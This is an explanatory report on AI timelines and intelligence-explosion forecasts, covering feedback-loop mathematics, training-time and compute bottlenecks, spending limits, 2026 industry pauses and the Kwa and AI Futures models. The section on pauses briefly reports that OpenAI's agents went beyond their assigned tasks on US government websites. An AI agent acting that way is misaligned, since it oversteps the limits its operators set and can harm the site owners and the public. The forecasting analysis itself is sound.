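For a singularity, the time each round takes must also fall quickly enough. If each round takes 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), ten rounds take about three years, a thousand take seven and a half, and a million take more than 14. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much each round adds. If each round instead takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Growth is then singular even if each round adds only one point to a capability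 score.

Ord proves that growth can be singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. In his model, AI does the work that keeps computers doubling in speed, and faster computers make the AI work faster. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a new generation of chips always took at least six months to make, computers would be only 16 times as fast after four years.

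### When every generation needs three months of training

Suppose an AI company needs nine months of research and three months of training to produce its next model. Each model then does research twice as fast as the one before, but training always takes three months.

| Generation | Research | Training | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 3 months | 19.5 months |
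| 3 | 2.3 months | 3 months | 24.8 months |
| 4 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 28.9 months |
| 5 | 0.6 months | 3 months | 32.4 months |
| 14 | Less than an hour | 3 months | 60 months |

If training took no time, the company would complete infinitely many generations in 18 months. Because training does take time, it has not finished the second generation by then. It still completes 14 generations in five years, compared with five if research had never sped up. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the final model is about 16,000 times as capable as the first AI, instead of 32 times.

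By the fifth year, the company produces a new model every three months and capability grows 16-fold a year. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. If the gains also grew, so that successive models were 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors, four generations would bring a thousandfold improvement and the next four a further 67-million-fold improvement. Ord says others have neglected this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

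He finds it quite plausible that each round would instead improve AI by a constant proportion. Progress would then accelerate while automation shortened the time each generation took, become exponential at a fast rate once that time could fall no further, and level off near some ceiling.

Ord's argument rules out infinite progress, which hardly anyone expected, but leaves open how short a generation can become. He estimates that the loops take from seconds, for improving the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the most advanced chip-making machines. The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stayed the same. A steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

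Ord's results also show that forecasters can learn only a limited amount from a short record. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern would not lead to a singularity if it continued. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

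A capability measure can reach infinity while AI remains limited. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 attempts, later once in 1,000, and eventually never. Its average time between failures has become infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that AI no longer failed at the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it could still be worse than people at other things, such as learning from few examples.

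### Whether companies can shorten training

Training runs need not keep taking three months. A developer who finds a way to train equally good models with half the computation can finish a run in half the time. Two such improvements would cut a twelve-week run to three weeks, provided the developer can divide the work among enough chips.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. He roughly estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency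 was enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

Davidson concludes that retraining slows an explosion without blocking it. He also built a toy model in which AI automates all research while training runs still take 100 days. Software initially doubles in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity:

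| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Automation here arrives suddenly, before the company has shortened its training runs, so retraining makes the explosion about three times as long rather than 20% longer. The training delay would be shorter if AI took over research gradually, because the company would have time to shorten its runs along the way.

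In a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson considers an intelligence explosion that takes less than ten months unlikely if training runs still take three months when it begins, and much more plausible if they take one month or less. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools, could also make the explosion faster.

Lifland and colleagues cite a figure of around a year from Davidson, which lies between the 5 and 16 months in the middle row. But the toy model gives the time to infinity, and superintelligence would come sooner. In the 16-month case, the AI workforce is already a hundred times as productive after 200 days. All these figures depend on the assumption that software progress accelerates.

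### Several years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for the possibility that progress slows down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they simulate software progress after AI has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able copies working at 30 times human speed. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. The simulation draws its inputs from these ranges:

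| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in pace from doubling the researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. When five AI researchers were asked about it directly, their answers implied software progress about 10 times as fast. Their answers about each source of improvement separately implied 28 times as fast. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as their middle value, lower than these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

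The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into four months is about 40%, and the chance of fitting at least ten is about 10%. Three years of progress took the field from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden do not trust the exact numbers, and they describe their estimate of the room for improvement as partly guesswork.

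The 60% probability of three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up, and little on feedback. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so software alone must advance six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it is at least that large, so the probability would be almost the same if the pace jumped once and then stayed constant. Feedback matters more for fitting three years of progress into four months, which requires software to advance 18 times as fast as before. The initial speed-up has only about a 20% chance of being that large, while the full simulation, which includes feedback, gives a 40% probability.

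They also tested a version in which companies have to retrain their models and gradually shorten the training runs, and the probabilities hardly changed. In another version, AI takes over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about a third. But that version also starts earlier, with higher returns and more room for improvement, so the gradual start alone does not explain the increase.

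### The stages in AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give dates for particular milestones. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards. For each later stage, they estimate how long a fixed staff of human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work. A simulation raises the speed-up gradually from one stage to the next.

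| Stage | Median date | 80% interval | Human research needed for the next stage | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 95 years | 250 times |
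| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | – | 2,000 times |

The superhuman AI researcher in this forecast must be as good as the best human researcher, work 30 times as fast and run in 30 times as many copies. The superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the first speed-up by dividing the work into parts. A superhuman coder might make coding about a hundred times as fast, but they estimate that software research as a whole would go only five times as fast. They based their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios.

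The median takeoff lasts 13 months, but the intervals are very wide. For the step from superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, the 80% interval for how long human researchers would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. Their group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

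The two pairs of forecasters measure progress differently, which makes Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast look far more extreme than Davidson and Houlden's. Kokotajlo and Lifland's human research times add up to 118 years, but they assume a fixed staff and fixed chips, so progress slows as the problems get harder. Davidson and Houlden measure progress at the recent pace, with companies adding both staff and chips, and estimate that the same stretch would take roughly ten years. The 13-month takeoff is therefore about 110 times as fast as a fixed human team, but only about nine times as fast as recent progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

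### The case for a slow takeoff

Naam expects AI to progress very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but not to explode. If his estimate of the loop's strength (0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is just enough for an explosion) works like the gain in an ordinary feedback loop, an outside improvement of 1% grows to only about 1.1% or 1.25% after all the feedback. The pace would then depend almost entirely on what people and new chips contribute. Ege Erdil allowed for a somewhat larger effect in a 2025 essay with a co-author. He doubted that a software explosion could last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about a year of progress at the recent rate.

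A takeoff of months, unlike these views, assumes that AI's growing research ability would outweigh the growing difficulty of research for a long time. Davidson and Houlden leave this open, since their range for r includes both acceleration and slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume much more, with a speed-up that rises from 5 to 2,000 on a fixed stock of training compute. If the speed-up stayed at 25 after the superhuman AI researcher arrived, the remaining 114 years of human research would take more than four and a half years instead of nine months.

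A second assumption is about what AI researchers can teach their successors. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimistic account, in which AI automates its own research and then learns other kinds of work from artificial data within months. Learning from artificial data already works fairly well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Few such checks exist for negotiating a contract or running a hospital, so even better AI may have to learn these skills from real experience, which takes time to collect.

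In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues on similar grounds that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. Ord also points out that unlimited effective compute might not help today's methods with tasks whose results are hard to score. A company could therefore have a rapid software explosion and end up with a superhuman AI researcher that is still worse than people at much other work. Optimists reply that such an AI researcher could invent a method that learns as efficiently as people do and so needs only a little real experience. If they are wrong, the date of general superintelligence depends on how fast AI can gather experience outside the company, even if AI research speeds up a hundredfold.

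## Limits on spending, chips and power, and deliberate slowdowns

Many forecasters think an intelligence explosion is more likely in any one of the next few years than in any one of the years just after. Scott Alexander's June 2026 forecast for AGI, for example, puts the first 25% of his probability in about a year and a half, the next 25% in the seven years after that, and the third 25% in the following eleven. The main reason is that AI has improved through inputs, above all computing power, that grow much faster than the economy that pays for them. This growth has to slow eventually, and if AI has not automated its own research by then, the wait could be long. Companies and governments may also slow AI down on purpose, a possibility most early forecasts left out.

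### Why the yearly chance falls

Nobody knows how much training compute an AI would need to take over AI research. Suppose a forecaster thinks the amount is probably between what today's largest training run used and about 3,000 times as much, a range covered by five fivefold increases. She gives each increase a 16% chance of being the one that is enough, and leaves 20% for the possibility that AI needs even more compute or something other than compute.

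If training compute grows fivefold a year, companies take one step a year and cover the range in five years. If it grows only 1.5 times a year, each step takes four years and the whole range takes 20. In this example, growth drops after the third year:

| Period | Growth in training compute | Chance of crossing the threshold | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 5 times a year | 16% a year | 48% |
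| Years 4 to 11 | 1.5 times a year | 4% a year | 80% |

Her yearly probability falls by three-quarters, although her view of the threshold has not changed. Her median date is the middle of year 4. If growth dropped one year earlier, her cumulative probability would be only 32% when it dropped and would not reach 50% until the middle of year 7. A one-year disagreement about when growth slows can therefore move a median by three years.

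A company with a flat budget would multiply its computing power by roughly 1.5 each year, because AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026).

Better software could offset part of the slowdown in compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that continued regardless of hardware, effective compute would grow 17.5-fold a year before the slowdown and about fivefold a year after it. Covering the same range of effective compute would then take 1.7 times as long, instead of four times. But in the paper's model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so it slows in proportion and covering that range does take four times as long.

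### What the growth costs

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI has limited data on the leading companies' models after early 2025, so the recent trend is less certain. These are its latest figures for the main inputs, from *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026):

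| Input | Recent growth | Current level |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023 | – |
| Largest data centre, by power | Doubles every ten months | Close to one gigawatt |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | – | Equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips |
| Capital spending on AI | About 70% a year at the largest cloud companies | Approaching $1 trillion a year across the industry |

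Training compute has outgrown the supply of chips partly because companies have made training runs longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Companies can't keep lengthening runs forever, because eventually it is better to start later with newer chips and methods. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing made up for it, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about threefold.

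The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the total at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

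To keep up fourfold growth at that stage, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Doubling alone would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, about a quarter of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Without that speedup, it still does not expect progress to stop, because companies could keep adding chips on a constant budget and training new models.

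Physical bottlenecks could slow growth sooner. In 2025, the shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and in the advanced packaging that connects the memory to the processors, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers consider electric power a smaller obstacle than many people think. In April 2025, they projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the record power capacity for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach nine gigawatts about a year earlier than projected.

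Raw computing power may also understate how many AI researchers a company can run. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which agents depend on heavily. The AI workforce could therefore grow rapidly even while companies lack the compute for ever larger training runs.

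### When growth will slow

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip manufacturing, training data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. It concluded that companies could probably carry out runs of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 400 times the size of the largest run Epoch AI lists, the 2025 run for xAI's Grok 4. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, they would reach that size in 2029.

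The study asked what was feasible, not whether investors would pay for it. In September 2025 Epoch AI published two rather different forecasts within two weeks. *AI in 2030* forecasts that all the main inputs will keep growing to 2030, and names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see how one generation of products sells before they pay for the next. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If each further tenfold increase took six months longer than the last, growth would fall to about 3.3 times a year and then to 2.6.

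Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", as he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. He argues that recent progress came partly from expanding reinforcement learning while it still used a small share of total compute. If a company uses 100 units of compute for a model's initial training and 10 for reinforcement learning, raising the 10 to 100 brings the total from 110 to 200, less than twice as much. The next tenfold increase brings it to 1,100, more than five times as much. Ord thinks both increases are possible, but that further gains will then take much more compute. He allows that researchers may find something new to scale.

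Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed counts against that forecast, but it provides little evidence about 2027, when he expects the larger slowdown.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Another advance like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Natural text for training would run out at about the same time as the slowdown. A commenter in another discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects fairly quick growth until 2029–2031, by which time companies would be training on five-gigawatt systems.

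Whitfill and colleagues calculated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models have the same design but different amounts of training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

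They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time on those tasks would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

That calculation starts from the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. At the recent rate of about four months, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% success in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. Limits on spending therefore matter much less to a forecaster who trusts the recent trend. They also matter less to one who expects a software explosion, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude from their model by assumption.

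### Whether revenue can pay for more

OpenAI argues that better models attract more customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly reached about $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending.

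One counterargument is that a task twice as long replaces only twice as much paid work, so the value of AI cannot keep up with its costs if they more than double each time task length doubles. But a system that can run a whole project may be worth far more than several that each handle a small piece of it, because nobody has to divide and supervise the work. Revenue growth in 2026 supports this more optimistic view.

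However, more spending does not immediately produce more chips. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after falling by around 30% a year. A company that triples its budget while prices rise by 30% gets only 2.3 times as much compute. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Revenue can therefore postpone the slowdown by several years if chip production and data-centre construction keep pace, but it does little to help a company get more chips next year.

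In spring 2026, Todd thought that existing trends alone would probably bring something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years. That would be 2029 or 2030, close to when many of these writers expect compute growth to slow. If progress is even slightly slower than he expects, much of the remaining work would have to be done after compute growth slows.

### Pauses and pacing in 2026

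OpenAI slowed its own work twice during the year. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release while it tightened security and monitoring. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

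In late September, OpenAI suspended training of its newest models after reporting that its agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks on US government websites. According to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and said it expected to pause again as new problems arose. By 18 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the suspension did not keep new models off the market for long.

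Between these two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that they seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He rejected a complete halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

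On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Those terms may make AI development safer, but they do not limit its speed. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not slow AI development.

Coordination between companies also carries legal risk. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the developers, claiming that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of their subscriptions and breaks antitrust law, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and hoped for a government exemption, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

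On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January, citing safety and security concerns, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on security. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, and began transferring more than a hundred others. Altman and Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

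*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and pace frontier AI development. Anthropic had by then started working with embedded evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) supports the idea but says the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised.

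### How many months a slowdown would add

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might bring "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. The measures he has since proposed would probably gain less time. The one that matters most for forecast dates is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could later lengthen this period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

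In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delays with the AI Futures Project's model. He generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model.

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
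| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A waiting period lengthens each round of the feedback loop, so its effect builds up over several generations of AI. Postponing one training run by six weeks has no such cumulative effect. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei also expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues as before, so moving staff to safety work could add to the delay.

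A delay at one company also matters less if a competitor is close behind. If Anthropic were on track to reach a SAR four months before anyone else but slowed down by a year, the world's first SAR would arrive only four months later. A pause in training delays progress by less than the length of the pause if data-centre construction continues, because the company resumes with more chips. Lifland's group therefore prefers limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research.

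The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to the slowdown. Such an agreement could move dates by more than any of the technical disagreements among the November forecasters. The measures in place by early December would move them by weeks at most, too little to explain the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2040.

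### Forecasts that may change the outcome

Lifland and colleagues predict a SAR in 2027 and, in the same post, urge the industry to pause. If the industry did so, a SAR would not arrive in 2027, and the forecast might be part of the reason. The forecast allows for this because it is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown."

An unconditional forecast is harder to state because publishing it can change the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and suppose that the chance of a slowdown is half the probability she publishes. If she publishes 60%, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the true probability is 48%. If she publishes 50%, the chance of a slowdown is 25% and the true probability is 50%, which matches her forecast.

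Publishing a forecast can also bring an intelligence explosion closer. Investors who believe that AI will soon automate research may pay for more chips, and companies may hurry because they fear coming second. A forecaster can rarely know whether a forecast will do more to speed up development or to slow it, so it is more useful to publish separate probabilities for a world with a slowdown and a world without one. Mowshowitz similarly advises people who rely on forecasts to make plans that would work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and would not fail if development takes longer.

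A forecaster can also use a vague condition to excuse a wrong forecast. If no SAR arrives in 2027, almost any pause could be called the "substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland himself estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets a SAR back by only days, so it should not count. Forecasters could prevent this by setting a threshold in advance, such as a slowdown that would delay a SAR by at least three months under their own model. Smaller pauses would then not excuse a missed forecast, while a slowdown that met the threshold would leave it untested.

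## Models that turn assumptions into dates

A full timelines model combines the four premises in one calculation. The modeller supplies growth rates for computing power and staff, a rule for how much research an AI of a given ability can do, and a rule for how much harder each software improvement is than the last. A program then steps forward through time. At each step, chips and software determine the AI's ability, which determines the share of research it does, and the research determines how good the software is at the next step. A milestone arrives when the AI's ability or its share of research reaches a chosen level.

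Because the inputs are uncertain, modellers usually draw each one from a range, run the program many times and report the median date.

### Two earlier models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One possibility was that such an AI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. Cotra combined five guesses into a weighted average, then calculated when larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make a training run of that size possible. The AI Futures Project gives her median as 2050, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2053.

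Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept this kind of threshold and added a feedback loop. Davidson split AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from an AI that can do 20% of them to one that can do them all. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, so the remaining tasks come within reach sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median for AGI ten years earlier, to 2043. The AI Futures Project gives the median as 2040.

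Both models' assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, but their assumed rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. It had algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's later data show efficiency roughly tripling. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow a billionfold in a little over 13 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, and in less than nine if their efficiency tripled.

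Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already found the easy gains. She lowered the estimate further because nobody could yet test algorithms directly on the kind of AI she was forecasting. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

By 2022, Cotra had shortened her own estimate to 2040. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but also that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it is run with newer data on compute and algorithms. His later work on software explosions estimates how long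 one would take rather than when it would start.

### Kwa's model, step by step

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and is simple enough to follow by hand.

The first step is to calculate effective compute, the amount of computing power C multiplied by software efficiency S. The second step converts effective compute into f, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

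f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v, the automation velocity, measures how quickly the automated share of tasks rises as effective compute grows. That share follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and then more slowly as it approaches 100%. At 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, effective compute has to grow 17-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

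The third step divides the human researchers, L, among the tasks AI cannot do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. Kwa assumes that the tasks AI can do never hold up the research, and that extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another.

The last step gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

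growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to progress, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The new value of S goes back into the first step, and the calculation repeats.

| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Software progress in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
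| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that total | 12% to 35% |
| Research staff | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these basically educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (he writes both "mid" and "late" in his note). In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

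With every range set to its midpoint, the equations give early 2033. By then, effective compute has grown about two-million-fold, because there is 280 times as much computing power and software is about 7,500 times as efficient. But growth in software efficiency has slowed from fivefold a year in 2026 to about 2.6-fold a year. At 99% automation, each remaining task has a hundred times as many people working on it as it would without AI, but with α at 0.21, this makes software improve only 2.6 times as fast. The rising difficulty of research and the slower growth of computing power more than cancel that gain.

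Kwa's model forecasts automation and does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion. He deliberately left out research taste, which could make progress much faster once AI's judgement exceeds that of the best researchers. He also excluded feedback from the wider economy.

### Changing one input at a time

The table below changes one input and leaves the others at their midpoints. The dates are approximate.

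| Input changed | New value | 99% automation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Early 2033 | – |
| Slowness of automation (midpoint 2.85) | 1.5 | Late 2028 | 4 years earlier |
| | 4.2 | Early 2038 | 5 years later |
| Difficulty exponent (midpoint 0.65) | 0.3 | Early 2030 | 3 years earlier |
| | 1 | Mid-2035 | 2.5 years later |
| Growth in computing power from 2029 | Stays at 2.6-fold a year | Early 2032 | 1 year earlier |
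| | 1.5-fold a year | End of 2034 | 2 years later |
| | 1.25-fold a year | Early 2038 | 5 years later |
| Share automated in January 2026 (midpoint 37.5%) | 50% | Early 2032 | 1 year earlier |
| | 25% | Spring 2034 | 1 year later |
| Software progress in January 2026 | Threefold a year | Mid-2033 | 5 months later |

Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, which also varies the other inputs, gives similar results. He gets dates in 2034 when β is 0.9, and dates in 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6. The method used in the table gives late 2034 when β is 0.9 and late 2035 when 1/v is 3.6.

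The slowness of automation is the most important input because it determines how much AI has to improve. With a value of 1.5, effective compute has to grow about 2,000-fold to reach 99% automation, and with a value of 4.2, two-billion-fold. Nobody has measured this input well. Kwa's colleague David Rein would put its lower end at 2.1, which would rule out the earliest dates.

The initial rate of software progress matters much less than one might expect. If software improves only threefold a year, the easier improvements also run out more slowly, so later progress slows less. According to Kwa, labour's share of α + ζ also has little effect, because labour (through automation) and compute both grow quickly.

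Kwa assumes a fixed path for computing power, so his analysis does not test the effect of changing it. Slowing to 1.5-fold growth from 2029, roughly what flat budgets would bring, delays the date by only two years in this model, because AI already does 88% of research tasks when the slowdown begins. The delay would be longer if automation is further away.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as a situation where compute and staff growth slow around 2030, no new kind of AI model appears, and companies find nothing new worth scaling. Many sceptics expect something close to that, so his exception covers much of the disagreement. Even without a wall, the slowest automation in his range gives a date after 2036, though he treats such extreme values as unlikely.

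### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 and has revised it several times. The model separates coding from research taste, so it can continue past the automation of research, the point at which Kwa's model stops. The project describes three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder. The original version extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help to researchers along the way, and for the possibility that later doublings of the horizon are easier. Since August 2026, the forecasters have also used coding uplift and revenue to estimate the compute requirement, and each forecaster weights the three methods differently.

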